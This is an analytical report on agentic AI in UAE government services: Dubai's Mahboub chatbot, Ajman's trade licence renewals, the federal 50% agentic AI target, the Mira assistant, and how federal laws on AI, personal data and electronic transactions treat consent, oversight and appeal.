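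Even so, the driver has more control here than AutoGov would give her, going by its published descriptions. She is in the conversation when the software acts, knows what she asked for, and can refuse to pay, but this means she has to be present.

### Whether the public can use it

Emarat Al Youm's report of 22 October, published before the public opening, gave no opening date. On 1 November, Saseendran wrote in *Dubai motorists to face less traffic and get faster RTA services* that the upgraded platform "already enables customers to complete five vehicle licensing services entirely online". She wrote that customers could find it on the RTA's app, its website and WhatsApp. WAM's Arabic report of the same day, which Al Bayan carried, also described the five services in the present tense.

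The RTA doesn't seem to have announced a launch in between. Up to mid-November, its *Press Releases* page listed the October upgrade and the new AI strategy, but no separate public launch of Mahboub.

The simplest explanation is that the RTA opened at least part of the upgrade around the end of October without publicising the launch. The November reports may instead have used the new version's name for older functions, since Mahboub could already renew vehicle registrations, check identities and take payments. Either way, a driver can very likely renew a registration in Mahboub today. It is less certain that the software will settle the fines and go on to the renewal by itself after one request. An account from a driver who had done this, or a launch date from the RTA, would settle the question.

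### Targets in the RTA's AI strategy

The November reports came from the launch of the RTA's updated AI strategy by its director general, Mattar Al Tayer. The strategy covers 41 areas of the authority's work, and the RTA aims to move half of its operations and services to agentic AI over two and a half years. It plans 40 AI products in the first two stages and has completed 11 of them.

The RTA wants Mahboub to double the speed of service. It also wants to raise the share of services delivered through the platform to 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by the end of 2027, according to Saseendran. The RTA didn't say what these are percentages of.

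If the RTA means a share of transactions across all its digital channels, the target looks unachievable. Those channels handled 628 million transactions in 2025, so 10% would be about 63 million a year, and Mahboub had completed 800,000 in total by August 2025. A share of the RTA's 105 digital services is more plausible. Ten per cent would be 10 or 11 services, about twice the present five, and 50% would be a little over 50. But by the end of 2025 Mahboub already had 32 interactive services, or 30% of the total. The RTA must therefore be counting only the services that the upgraded version can complete in full, or measuring against a narrower total such as vehicle licensing.

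The strategy's other customer targets are easier to understand. The RTA wants to cut processing times for cases and complaints by 20 to 30%, waiting times at its service centres by 14 to 16%, and the time staff there need to deliver a service by 15 to 20%. A more capable chatbot could help cut waiting times by keeping simple renewals out of the queue. But the customers still queuing would tend to have more difficult cases, which would make the delivery-time target harder to meet.

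Two other products in the strategy affect officials' work. One deals with no-objection certificates, which companies need before they carry out work near the RTA's roads and other assets. The software guides applicants, checks their documents and gives engineering information to the people who approve the request. The RTA issues about 130,000 certificates a year and hopes to save more than 700,000 days annually by making reviews three times as fast. That is over five days per certificate, which implies that a review now takes about eight days. Officials still make the decision but have less preparation to do.

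The other product audits licensing documents. RTA staff currently check a sample, while the software is supposed to check every document in the seven priority services it covers, look for anomalies and recommend corrections. A driver might never know it exists, but it could matter more to her than the chatbot if it wrongly flagged her papers. The RTA expects it to save more than 25,000 hours of manual work a year. Staff will have to spend some of that time reviewing what the software flags, since checking every document will turn up many more apparent problems than checking a sample.

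### Whether Mahboub starts anything itself

In every published description, Mahboub acts only after a customer writes to it. Emarat Al Youm's account of the upgrade begins with the customer's request, and neither Saseendran nor WAM describes a renewal that the software starts on its own.

In August 2025 the RTA described Mahboub as part of a policy of "integrated, seamless, and proactive digital services". Dubai Media Office also linked Madinati, the damage-reporting service, to a shift toward proactive services, although Madinati acts only after a resident sends a photo. According to Al Bayan, Al Tayer said at the November launch that the RTA was aiming to develop proactive and personalised services.

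This limits how much Mahboub can do about one of the more common registration problems. Dubai Police had issued nearly 50,000 fines to drivers with expired registrations in 2026 by the start of November, according to The National's *Dubai Police issue nearly 50,000 fines to drivers with expired registration* (2026). Some of those drivers may have put off renewing because it was a nuisance, and a quicker chat could help them. Others may have had a car that would fail its inspection, or fines they couldn't afford. Drivers who forgot won't think to message Mahboub either.

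The automatic renewal that the RTA offered in 2018 suited forgetful drivers better because the expiry date triggered it. The RTA could combine the two services by having Mahboub message drivers a month before their registration expires, list their fines and the renewal fee, and ask for approval. Drivers would still decide whether to pay, but they would no longer have to remember the date.

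## Ajman's trade licence renewals

Unlike Mahboub, Ajman's renewal service contacts the customer first. Its software notifies a business owner before the trade licence expires, and an assistant then takes the owner through the renewal. A trade licence is the permit a business needs to operate. The Ajman Department of Economic Development renews it for one to three years at a time, according to its *Commercial License Renewal Service*.

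### Why the licence depends on a lease

A business can renew its licence only if it has a valid lease on its premises and a second authority, the Municipality and Planning Department, has certified, or attested, the lease. The emirate presumably requires a lease because it shows that the business has a real address where inspectors can find it. The Ajman Department of Economic Development also requires an attested lease before it issues a first licence.

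Ajman relaxed this rule in April 2020, early in the pandemic. It let businesses renew without a lease for three months if they supplied one within a month after that period ended, according to Khaleej Times' *Combating coronavirus* (2020).

Renewing both documents is expensive. Suppose the print shop is in Ajman and pays 60,000 dirhams a year in rent. Attesting a commercial lease costs 5% of the annual rent, or 3,000 dirhams, plus a cleaning fee of at least 600, according to the Government of Ajman's *Authentication of Lease Contract for Commercial Purposes*. The licence adds 2,810 dirhams in fixed fees and at least 1,000 for the Chamber of Commerce, according to the Government of Ajman's *Renew Trade License*. If the municipality charges the same for a renewed lease as for a new one, the owner would pay more than 7,400 dirhams, or about $2,000. She would want to see those amounts before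 software paid them.

### One completed renewal

On 23 July 2026, Ajman announced that it had completed the UAE's "first government transaction to renew a trade licence using Agentic AI". The wording comes from WAM's English text, which Aletihad published as *Ajman becomes first government in UAE to launch headless government services* (2026).

The announcement describes one transaction. It omits the business's name, how long the renewal took, whether the lease also needed renewing, and whether the customer was an ordinary applicant or one the government had chosen for a trial. It presents the transaction as the launch of a service whose first phase covers only trade licence renewals, but doesn't give the number of businesses that could use it from that day.

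The service was on display again in October at an AI exhibition in Abu Dhabi. The economic department showed the licence renewal and the municipality showed the lease renewal, according to a WAM report carried by Al Bayan. The report gives no number of renewals, though the service was more than two months old by then.

### From the notice to the new licence

The service begins with an automatic notice before the licence expires. Nobody has said how long before, which matters if a business has to arrange its lease first. The Ajman Department of Economic Development lists charges for businesses that haven't renewed within a month of expiry, and counts part of a month's delay as a full month.

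The notice contains a link to an assistant in AjmanOne, the emirate's government app. People already use the app to pay bills and use different departments' services, and they can log in with UAE PASS, according to the Department of Digital Ajman's *AjmanOne*. The same department built the renewal system.

The government therefore contacts the print shop owner first, but under the published process she still has to act. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the software will renew her licence if she ignores the notice.

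When she opens the link, the service checks with the municipality whether her lease is still valid. If it is, she can go straight to the licence. If it has expired, the assistant takes her to the lease renewal and then back to the licence, so she doesn't have to work out which department to approach next. This is the most useful part of the design, because otherwise an owner may not learn about the lease problem until halfway through the licence renewal.

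The software can't renew the lease by itself, because the landlord has to agree to a new term and rent. In the municipality's ordinary procedure, the tenant also approves the request with a digital ID, and the municipality allows one day for the service. A disagreement about the rent could hold up the licence for much longer.

The software company UnifyApps describes a way of handling this in a customer story, *Unifying government services into a proactive, AI-Native digital experience*. The customer is an unnamed "UAE Digital Authority", but the story's images carry the label "Digital Ajman". The parties to a lease renewal use "digital negotiation", which leaves a record of what they agreed. Ajman's announcement doesn't mention negotiation, so UnifyApps may have built this feature or only designed it.

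Even with a valid lease, a business may be unable to renew. A branch can't renew until the main business has renewed its own licence, and some high-risk activities need approval from other authorities. The announcement doesn't say whether the assistant checks either requirement.

The announcement also doesn't mention payment, although an ordinary renewal requires one before the owner receives the new licence. The owner presumably pays in AjmanOne. An assistant would need to take the amount from the department's billing system, because the two official pages on renewals disagree: one lists a fee of 110 dirhams for two registrations and the other lists 400. An assistant that had read only one page would quote its figure without mentioning the discrepancy, which a person might notice and phone to ask about.

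### What "headless" means

Ajman calls this a headless service. In software, the "head" is the part people see, such as a web form. An ordinary online service often ties its rules and records to its own form, so a government that wants to offer the same service in an app or a chat has to rebuild much of it. A headless service keeps the rules and records separate from the form, so any approved program can use it to check whether a lease is valid, what the fee is, or whether the service will accept an application.

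The Department of Digital Ajman said this lets a service run on existing and future digital channels without being rebuilt for each one, according to WAM's Arabic text, which Al Bayan carried. For now, customers read the notice, approve the renewal and pay on AjmanOne. In the PDF version of its story, UnifyApps (2026) also lists WhatsApp and web portals, which the July announcement doesn't mention.

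The Arabic equivalent of "headless" translates literally as "services without an interface", which could wrongly suggest that the customer never has to look at anything. The National described the headless model as one "in which a transaction is fully automated", but whether a service has an interface doesn't determine how automated it is. A headless service could require ten approvals, and a service with a web form could run without any once someone had submitted the form.

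### How far it runs by itself

Published accounts differ on how much the customer has to do. Fast Company Middle East's *Ajman becomes the first UAE government to deploy agentic AI* makes some of the strongest claims, including that the system renews licences before businesses apply.

| Account | What it says about automation | What it says about approval |
|---|---|---|
| The National | The transaction was "fully automated" | The system "requests approval" |
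| Fast Company Middle East | The service is a shift to "autonomous execution" | The AI "secures approvals" |
| WAM in English, carried by Aletihad | The licence renewal "continues automatically" after the lease | The system requests approval |
| WAM in Arabic, carried by Al Bayan | The service deals with the complexity in the background | The system asks for approval, and the customer decides at every main step |

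The four accounts are not independent, since they share the same quotations from officials and the same sequence of steps. None quotes the owner of the business. They differ mostly in how each outlet summarised or shortened the announcement. The Arabic text is the fullest and the only one to state that the customer remains the decision-maker at each main step.

"Requests approval" could mean approval from the customer or from an official. The customer is more likely, because in the Arabic text the system asks for approval before it coordinates the steps with the departments. Fast Company's phrase "secures approvals" sounds more like software collecting permissions from officials, but its article also describes a notice and an assistant that the owner has to use.

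The renewal therefore appears to be less than "fully automated". The software sends the notice, checks whether the lease is a problem and puts the steps in order, but the customer approves the main steps as the renewal proceeds. The announcement doesn't list those steps, so the customer might approve the lease, the licence and the payment separately, or get fewer requests. Either way, she has more say than under the standing consent that Abu Dhabi describes for AutoGov.

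It is less clear what officials still do. The Department of Digital Ajman said that agentic services in general need continuous monitoring and human supervision where necessary to succeed, but it didn't say which renewals would go to an employee.

Ajman has described the automation of another service much more explicitly. In August 2026 the municipality began cancelling digital leases automatically once the landlord and tenant agreed, Emarat Al Youm reported. The parties don't have to attach documents or wait for staff to review the request, so no official decides whether to approve it. There is no comparable statement about the licence renewal.

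UnifyApps' wording adds to the doubt about whether the renewal uses an AI agent or a fixed script. The company applies the term "AI agent" to a different product, which answers residents' questions from more than 900 documents, and calls the licence renewal a "proactive digital renewal with dependency checks". A script could run those checks while a language model handles the conversation. Marketing copy is thin evidence, but Ajman hasn't published a technical description that would settle the matter.

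### Who was first

Nine months before Ajman's transaction, Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement had announced that AutoGov renewed licences automatically.

Both governments could still be right, because Ajman's claim covers only a completed trade licence renewal by agentic AI. Abu Dhabi hasn't said whether AutoGov handles trade licences, and it hasn't published a completed renewal of one. If AutoGov renewed a trade licence before July 2026 and counts as agentic, Ajman's claim is wrong, but the public record doesn't show whether that happened.

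Fast Company's headline goes further and calls Ajman the first UAE government to use agentic AI for any customer transaction. That claim is hard to defend because TAMM's AI Assistant could already complete many services for users. The headline would be true only if agentic AI were defined to exclude all of that work but include Ajman's one renewal.

WAM's English headline also claims that Ajman was the first government in the country to launch headless services. Another emirate could have done so earlier without announcing it, because customers can't see how engineers have built a service.

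### Speed and volume

Ajman hasn't published how long a renewal takes with the assistant. For the ordinary service, the economic department promises 10 minutes, while the emirate's main website lists 15. UnifyApps claims "end-to-end renewal in under 5 minutes". That would save an owner about five to ten minutes.

The company compares its system with "days of processing and physical visits", which makes the improvement look larger. That description may have been true for owners whose leases had expired, but it doesn't match the official times for the licence alone. If a renewal with an expired lease includes the municipality's one-day service, it is unlikely to take under five minutes.

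UnifyApps' page with the five-minute figure was online by April 2026, three months before Ajman announced its first completed renewal. The figure therefore probably comes from a test or a projection, unless the July renewal wasn't the first.

There is no published count of renewals since July. The economic department's website shows that 10,247 users have used its licence renewal service, but it gives no period and doesn't separate those who used the assistant from those who used service centres or online forms. Judging by that number, Ajman seems to have enough renewals for a real trial. Even a few hundred through the assistant would show how often owners finish, how often the lease stops them, and how often an employee has to step in.

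### The Ajman AI Programme and Amna

Sheikh Ammar bin Humaid Al Nuaimi, Ajman's crown prince, presented the July renewal as a practical step under the Ajman AI Programme, which aims to launch 100 initiatives across the emirate's government. Two weeks later the programme entered its implementation phase. According to Al Bayan, this phase included a full inventory of the AI that departments already used and a common framework for approving initiatives, setting risk levels and deciding which models to allow.

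Ajman had therefore completed its showcase transaction before it finished the rules for such projects. The crown prince had said in July that the emirate was developing its AI within a clear framework for governance and accountability, but in August officials were still preparing the programme's common framework. The departments involved may well have had adequate rules of their own, and a licence renewal is a fairly low-risk place to start.

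The number of AI initiatives at Ajman Municipality is a poor measure of how many services run by themselves, because some are tools a shop owner would never deal with directly, such as software that checks suppliers' invoices and traps that use cameras to identify pests. The municipality planned to carry out 25 initiatives by September 2026, according to Zawya's *Ajman Municipality to roll out 25 AI initiatives by September 2026*. By 29 September it was working on 27, and its chairman told staff to continue until all were finished, Al Bayan reported.

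Other services do act for customers. Emarat Al Youm reported that in October the Ajman Chamber of Commerce launched an agent that completes applications for certificates of origin, which show where exported goods were made.

On 7 December 2026 the crown prince launched Amna, an assistant that submits service requests for customers. Customers were due to get access within days in AjmanOne's chat section, and later through the government's call centre, according to WAM's Arabic report in Al Bayan. The first phase covers 14 services, all from the Municipality and Planning Department.

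WAM's report doesn't mention trade licences, which are the economic department's responsibility. It also doesn't list the 14 services or explain how Amna relates to the assistant that handled the July renewal. If the services include attesting commercial leases, the print shop owner could ask Amna to deal with the lease but would still have to renew the licence through the other assistant, unless the two are the same software.

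Telephone access would help owners who dislike apps, but it would make approval harder. A caller can't look over an itemised bill of 7,400 dirhams, so Amna would have to read out the charges or send them to the caller's phone before the caller agreed. The government would also need a secure way to identify the caller.

Adding trade licences to Amna would be a good test of the headless design. If the renewal service works with any channel, the Department of Digital Ajman should be able to connect it to the new assistant without rebuilding it.

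## Federal services and how the 50% target is counted

AutoGov, Mahboub and Ajman's licence renewals probably don't count toward the Cabinet's 50% target. Emirate governments run all three, and the officials in charge of the target have described it several times as federal.

### Emirate services and the federal target

On 18 May 2026 the Cabinet told ministries and other federal bodies to form teams to convert "at least 50 per cent of the federal services and operations", according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. A month later Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister who leads the project, described the target as half of "federal government operations, procedures and services", according to Sharjah24's *UAE targets 50% adoption of agentic AI across government by 2028* (2026). In October Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for artificial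 intelligence, told a conference in Dubai that the UAE aimed to deliver half of federal government services through AI agents, Emarat Al Youm reported.

Other statements refer only to the "UAE Government", which could include the emirates but in practice seems to mean the federal government. When the Cabinet approved Mira, the planned assistant for "UAE Government services", it instructed only federal entities to connect to it, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). Between April and early December, officials don't appear to have said that emirate services count.

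Officials and journalists often present federal and emirate work together, which makes the two easy to confuse. In May The National cited TAMM as part of the UAE's record just before mentioning the 50% goal. At a retreat for federal leaders the same month, the head of ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, described the company's 115 AI agents. WAM's October report presented the three services in much the same way.

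Including the emirates would also make the target harder to reach. Abu Dhabi alone offers 1,125 of its own services through TAMM. A fair national total would have to include all of those and the services of the other six emirates, so three agentic services would barely change the percentage.

The national identity card is a borderline case because it is a federal document that an emirate's software, AutoGov, may be able to renew. The federal authority that issues the card could reasonably count the renewal toward the 50% target, but the government would need a rule for services that belong to one government and run on another's software.

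Dubai has a separate programme for its own services. On 5 October 2026 it launched an accelerator, led by the Dubai Future Foundation, to assess hundreds of cases across 33 Dubai government entities, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). Mahboub fits much better in this programme than in the federal project. The RTA also has its own goal of moving half of its work to agentic AI within two and a half years, so a "50%" in a Dubai announcement may be unrelated to the Cabinet's target.

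### Services, operations or tasks

Officials have kept the figure of 50% since April, but they have changed what it is a share of.

| Date in 2026 | Occasion or speaker | What half refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Cabinet decision | Sectors and services, or sectors, services and operations |
| 12 May | Progress review | Sectors and services, or processes and services |
| 18 May | Cabinet framework | Federal services and operations |
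| 19 June | Al Gergawi | Federal operations, procedures and services |
| August | Workshop for federal officials | Operations, services and tasks |
| October | Al Olama | Federal services |
| 25 November | Cabinet strategy | Operations, services and procedures |
| 27 November | Sheikh Hamdan, deputy prime minister | Sectors, services and processes |

The August wording comes from ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026), and Sheikh Hamdan's wording comes from Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* (2026).

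Some of the variation in wording probably comes from translation. "Processes", "procedures" and "operations" overlap in English, and an Arabic report in Al Bayan on 27 November gave the target as "operations, procedures and services" in one paragraph and "operations and services" in another.

Whether the target counts tasks as well as services matters much more. The August workshop was about internal work, including strategy, foresight, policymaking and measuring government performance. If such tasks count, the government could reach 50% without changing half of the services people use.

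Al Olama's version is the strictest because it leaves out internal work. But it was probably shorthand rather than a new policy, since the Cabinet went back to the broader wording six weeks later.

The standard for calling something agentic also seems to have fallen. In April the prime minister promised "autonomous execution and decision-making". In May a Dubai government website, Dubai Protocol, reported on the progress review and described models that could execute tasks and make decisions independently. The strategy the Cabinet approved in November aims for "models supported by Agentic AI", according to Gulf News. That wording might cover a passport service in which an officer used an AI tool to check photographs but decided every application personally. The August workshop's principle, "human leads, AI enables", also fits this weaker standard.

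The stated deadline also varies slightly. Al Gergawi said "within the next two years" in June, and Al Olama said the coming two years in October. Taken literally, these statements would move the deadline from April 2028 to June and then October 2028. Both were most likely speaking loosely, but six extra months would lengthen the original period by a quarter.

### An invented example

Whether a government meets a 50% target can depend on the unit it counts. Suppose a small country has three agencies that use AI agents for some of their work. All the numbers in this example are invented and don't describe the UAE.

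| Agency | Services run by AI | Yearly transactions run by AI | Kinds of staff task done by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residence | 1 of 4 | 200,000 of 800,000 | 20 of 50 |
| Education | 4 of 6 | 60,000 of 100,000 | 40 of 60 |
| Licensing | 6 of 10 | 40,000 of 100,000 | 60 of 90 |
| **All three** | **11 of 20 (55%)** | **300,000 of 1 million (30%)** | **120 of 200 (60%)** |

The UAE meets the 50% target if it counts services, but not if it counts transactions. The residence agency handles most of the country's applications, and officials still process three of its four services. Counting services gives the agency's busiest service the same weight as a certificate that 50 people request in a year.

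Suppose four of the 11 AI-run services ask the user to confirm a payment. One is the residence agency's, and together the four account for 250,000 transactions. If this kind of step approval disqualifies a service, only seven of 20 services remain, or 35%, and the country misses the target on that measure too. The share of transactions that qualify drops to 5%. The figure for staff tasks stays at 60%, because customers, not staff, confirm the payments.

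Two other readings would give a higher score. If "sectors" means agencies, and an agency counts once it has one AI-run service, the score is 100%. If the government combines services and staff tasks into one list, the country passes with 131 of 220, or about 60%. Because 200 of the 220 entries are kinds of staff task, it would pass even if AI ran only a handful of the 20 services.

The UAE's actual numbers could be even more lopsided. The National reported that Presight, an Abu Dhabi AI company, says it processes two million decisions a day within the UAE government. That is more than 700 million a year. If these automated decisions counted as transactions, a few background systems could determine on their own whether the UAE meets the 50% target.

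Officials haven't said whether a service counts toward the target if customers must approve individual steps. If it doesn't, Mahboub and Ajman's renewals wouldn't count even if they were federal, since customers appear to confirm payments or other main steps in both. AutoGov would be more likely to count because it relies on standing consent. But this rule would reward ministers for removing confirmations that people may want. It would be better to count a service as agentic if the software does the work between approvals, and to report separately how many approvals remain.

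### Agents for federal staff

The first federal agents announced under the plan mostly help employees. The government launched four of them on 20 May 2026 at a retreat for more than 400 ministers and officials, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects, key features* (2026).

The procurement agent supports the teams that buy goods and services for the government. The tax-auditing agent helps check data and review taxes. The "customer happiness" agent finds information for the employees who answer customers' questions. The technical support agent manages IT services and helps technicians fix faults.

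The National wrote that officials had "unleashed AI agents to manage tax auditing, technical support and procurement", which makes the agents sound more independent than the launch announcement did. Only the technical support agent's official description uses the word "manages". The tax agent could greatly affect a business if it decided whom to audit or how much tax was owed, but the announcement describes something closer to an assistant for auditors and doesn't explain who makes the final decision.

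These agents may well be useful, since a taxpayer might get an answer sooner, and they could count toward a target that includes operations. They seem less like partial progress toward Al Olama's version, because none of the four is a service that residents can use directly, and the taxpayer would still file the same return.

The government said it had launched all four, so some employees can presumably use them. It didn't publish how many people used them, which ministries were involved or how much work the agents had completed.

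More agents should have followed by early September. On 10 June, the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs brought together officials from 50 federal entities and required each entity to choose at least one service or process to implement within 90 days, according to TAG 91.1's *UAE Government accelerates adoption of Agentic AI*. Officials promised to monitor the projects closely. If every entity met the deadline, the government would have at least 50 converted services or processes, but the November announcements don't give the total.

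One project per entity is a sensible start, but it falls short of half for any entity that offers more than two services. The workshop's priorities also included human resources, finance and procurement, so many entities could have met the requirement without changing a public service.

### Mira and FedAI

Mira is the first system in the federal plan that could change most public services. Sheikh Mohammed, the prime minister, unveiled it on 23 November 2026. According to Al Bayan, he described a personal assistant on the phone of every citizen, resident and visitor that answers questions, carries out transactions and coordinates with the departments involved. His examples included a parent asking about a child's progress at a government school, a pensioner checking a pension and a citizen renewing a passport. Older chatbots can handle the first two, which are requests for information, but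 the passport renewal would require the assistant to carry out a transaction.

The public can't use Mira yet, except in tests. The rollout begins in March 2027 with priority services, including residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare, according to Saseendran. The government aims to add all its other services by the end of that year.

In December it let visitors to the GITEX technology fair try Mira and comment on it. The demonstration covered services from 27 federal entities, including residency renewals, employment contracts, traffic fines and permits to import protected animals, according to Ata (2026), in *UAE residents can now test the future of government services at GITEX*. Testing with the public before launch is a good idea, and none of the three emirate services has described doing this on the same scale. But a trade fair is an easier test than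 everyday use, because visitors are likely to be more comfortable with technology than average and staff are standing nearby. Ata also doesn't make clear whether visitors completed real renewals or only tried out the steps.

Mira could make the 50% target very easy to meet or leave open whether it has been met, depending on how the government counts services. If every federal service is available through Mira by the end of 2027, and availability is enough to count, the government will reach 100% almost four months before the deadline. But Mira could offer a service just by collecting a person's documents, sending them to an official and reporting the answer two weeks later. That would save the applicant some trouble but leave the ministry's internal process unchanged.

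The overlap with emirate services isn't settled either. An Arabic headline in Al-Ittihad called Mira the unified and "exclusive" platform for UAE Government services, but Ata and Gulf News don't use the word "exclusive". If the government means it literally, TAMM might have to drop the 38 federal services it offers or pass those requests to Mira. Closing a channel that people already use would be odd, so "exclusive" may only mean that federal entities shouldn't build rival assistants.

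FedAI, the shared platform behind Mira and the staff agents, is where federal entities can build and run agents. The Cabinet approved its launch on 25 November. The platform should let one ministry reuse what another has built, through a single secure access point, instead of buying its own system. This could speed up the project considerably, because many entities need similar tools, such as a way to check documents. FedAI is infrastructure, though, so a ministry doesn't convert a service just by joining it.

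Sheikh Hamdan announced the platform's first 17 partners on 27 November. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) named five of them: Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud and the UAE's Arabic.AI. The partners will give federal entities access to AI models and other technology. The number of partners doesn't indicate how many services run on agents, since one supplier could support hundreds of services or none.

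On the same day, the government announced a different group of nine companies to help train 80,000 federal employees. Microsoft, Oracle and Google Cloud are in both groups. The training group also includes Amazon Web Services, Accenture and Presight, according to Al Bayan.

### Who checks progress

The main body in charge is the National Committee for the Agentic AI Project, which Al Gergawi chairs, with Haitham Al Rais as secretary-general. The committee divides the work into tracks, such as government services, strategy and staff training. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, who oversees the project, also chairs the ministerial council that the prime minister renamed in April as the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, according to the Dubai Media Office.

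Individual entities do much of the measuring. Under the May framework, each has a team, led by its minister or head, that sets targets and chooses the indicators for evaluating the change, the Dubai Media Office reported. This makes sense because a health ministry and a tax authority do very different work. But the government is assessing ministers on adoption, so a minister who can choose between counting services and counting tasks has an obvious reason to pick whichever gives the higher number. Entities could also choose incompatible measures, which would make it impossible to add up their results.

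The committee could prevent this by setting common definitions. It may have started doing so, since ANI reported that the August workshop covered "task classification frameworks". The government hasn't published them.

It also hasn't published a baseline that gives the total number of services or tasks and how many already ran on agentic AI in April 2026. Nobody can calculate a percentage without the total, or tell how much the project has changed without the April figure. The May progress review described the project's aims and the team's preparations, but neither it nor the November announcements gave a completion figure.

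In May the Cabinet approved a list of the federal services that will change in the first phase, divided into services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. The announcement doesn't name the services. Those shown at GITEX give some idea of what might be on the list, but the government hasn't said that the two match.

Individual bodies have added their own goals. Al Rais presented a plan to convert 75% of the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs' "operations and specialised functions", while the Presidential Court aims to convert 75% of its "services", according to Sharjah24. The two bodies announced these goals at the same workshop but used different units. The ministry's plan begins with an assessment phase, which should give at least one ministry a baseline.

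The November strategy has further targets that need a baseline even more. It aims to cut the time government operations take by at least half, and to improve the quality and accuracy of the government's work by 90%. The Cabinet may have meant removing 90% of errors, since a department that now gets 95% of its cases right can improve its accuracy by at most about 5%. Removing 90% of errors would be a demanding but meaningful goal. The department would have to get 99.5% of cases right, and to show that it had, it would first need to know its present error rate.

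According to Emarat Al Youm, Al Olama said in October that a federal "control tower" records what AI agents do and how they reach decisions, so that employees and other AI systems can audit them continuously. This system may be the best source of real figures, since its records could also show how many transactions each agent completes and how often an employee has to take over. The government could publish those totals without revealing anything about individual residents.

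## Consent, responsibility and appeal when software acts for a resident

A record of what an AI agent did helps a resident mainly if she can get a person to review it and undo a mistake. Three federal laws are relevant, but none seems to give users of AutoGov, Mahboub or Ajman's renewals a clear right to that review and correction. The newest, on AI in government, covers only federal bodies, and the personal data law exempts government bodies altogether. The electronic transactions law covers emirate services, but its main effect on them is to make automated acts binding. Emirates can add their own rules, and Dubai has a data law that aims partly to protect privacy, according to the UAE Government's *Data protection laws*.

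### The December 2026 law on AI in federal bodies

On 8 December 2026, more than seven months after the Cabinet set its 50% target, the UAE issued a decree-law on how federal bodies may use AI. It lets them use AI to carry out their functions and make decisions without each existing law having to be amended separately, as Al Amir reported in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (2026).

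The law also limits the Cabinet's promise of autonomous decision-making. It bars AI from exercising discretionary powers, meaning choices that legislation leaves to an official's judgement, but allows it to analyse cases and recommend decisions. Software could presumably renew a passport for anyone who meets fixed conditions. If the rules allow exceptions for late applicants, an official would have to decide whether to excuse someone who had been in hospital. This protects the late applicant only if the official really considers the case. An official who receives 200 recommendations a day and accepts nearly all of them has legal discretion but may not be using it.

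Federal bodies must assess a system's risks before and during its use, and people must oversee its output to a degree that fits the risk and the system's autonomy. Al Bayan, which gives the fullest account, adds that this oversight can take different forms. An official might approve each transaction or check a sample a month later, but only approval beforehand would stop a mistaken payment. The Cabinet has yet to issue the general rules that will settle such details. In June, Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* (2026) reported experts' warnings that governance must move from policy documents to operational controls. The Cabinet's rules could require such controls, for instance by making an agent stop before it pays a disputed charge.

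If AI plays a substantial part in preparing a decision that affects a person legally, the federal body must tell them so, subject to confidentiality and security. This could help someone work out what went wrong, for example if software matched them to another person's record. The law also preserves existing rights under other legislation to complain, object, appeal and ask for a review, but it doesn't create new ones.

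The disclosure rule may have a gap. According to Al Bayan, the law doesn't apply to AI that only generates content, analyses information or makes suggestions, and can't choose a course of action or carry out procedures with other tools. A program that recommends refusing an application but leaves the final decision to an officer could therefore fall outside the law, even if the officer nearly always follows the recommendation. The applicant would have as much reason to know about that program as about an agent. The published summaries don't make clear whether the law covers such programs.

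Nothing in those summaries indicates that the law applies to emirate governments' own services. It does cover outside bodies that carry out federal work, which TAG 91.1's *UAE issues law regulating use of AI in federal entities* describes as "entities and persons entrusted with tasks relating to government functions". If AutoGov renewed a national identity card for the federal authority, the law might therefore apply to that renewal, but it wouldn't apply to a car registration in the same app.

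In October the Al Bayan columnist Nidal Al Tunaiji asked who reviews an algorithm's decision and who is responsible if it is wrong. The new law makes the body with the power to take a federal decision responsible for it. The summaries of the law don't cover compensation, so this rule may mean only that a ministry can't blame its software.

### What the personal data law leaves out

Article 18 of the UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021), in force since January 2022, lets people object to decisions that result from automated processing, particularly those that have legal effects or harm them. They can also ask for a human review. The law defines automated processing to include systems with limited human supervision, so the definition would easily cover all three services.

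But Article 2 excludes government data and government bodies that control or process personal data. The exclusion isn't limited to federal bodies, so it appears to cover Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement, the RTA and Ajman's departments. If AutoGov arranged car insurance as part of a renewal, the law would normally apply to the insurer but not to the government.

Even if the law did apply, people who agree in advance to automated processing couldn't object to the resulting decisions. This would include AutoGov's users, who give standing consent. They could still ask for a human review, though the law doesn't explain how a review differs from an objection. The most sensible reading is that they couldn't object to a machine making the decision, but could ask a person to check whether the decision was correct.

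The law's conditions for valid consent are stricter than anything Abu Dhabi has published about AutoGov. The organisation must be able to prove that the person consented, the wording must be clear and easy to find, and the person must be able to withdraw easily at any time. Withdrawing doesn't undo what the organisation did beforehand. Abu Dhabi could adopt these conditions voluntarily, but they cover the use of data, not the spending of money. A car owner might want software to look up his fines but not to pay them.

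Complaints under the law go to the UAE Data Office, which can impose penalties. A March 2025 version of DataGuidance's *United Arab Emirates Federal* listed the office as not yet operational, more than three years after the law took effect. It may have opened since, but the exemption would probably leave it little power over the three services.

### When an automated act counts as the resident's own

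The UAE Government's *Federal Decree Law of 2021 on Electronic Transactions and Trust Services* (2021) covers both federal and local government. Under Article 28, authorities can issue licences and collect fees electronically with the same legal effect as on paper. Logging in with an approved digital identity can also satisfy a requirement to appear in person.

Under Article 12, an electronic document counts as the sender's own if it came from a system programmed to operate automatically "by or on behalf of" the sender. The licensing authority can therefore probably treat a renewal submitted by AutoGov as the car owner's application. However, the government programmed the system, and whether it was acting on the owner's behalf depends on what he agreed to. A clear record of his consent and its limits would matter a great deal in a dispute.

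Article 11 similarly lets two automated systems make a valid contract with no person involved at the time. If AutoGov bought a policy from an insurer's system, the car owner couldn't get out of it merely because no person had agreed to it at that moment. He would have to argue that the purchase went beyond the permission he gave.

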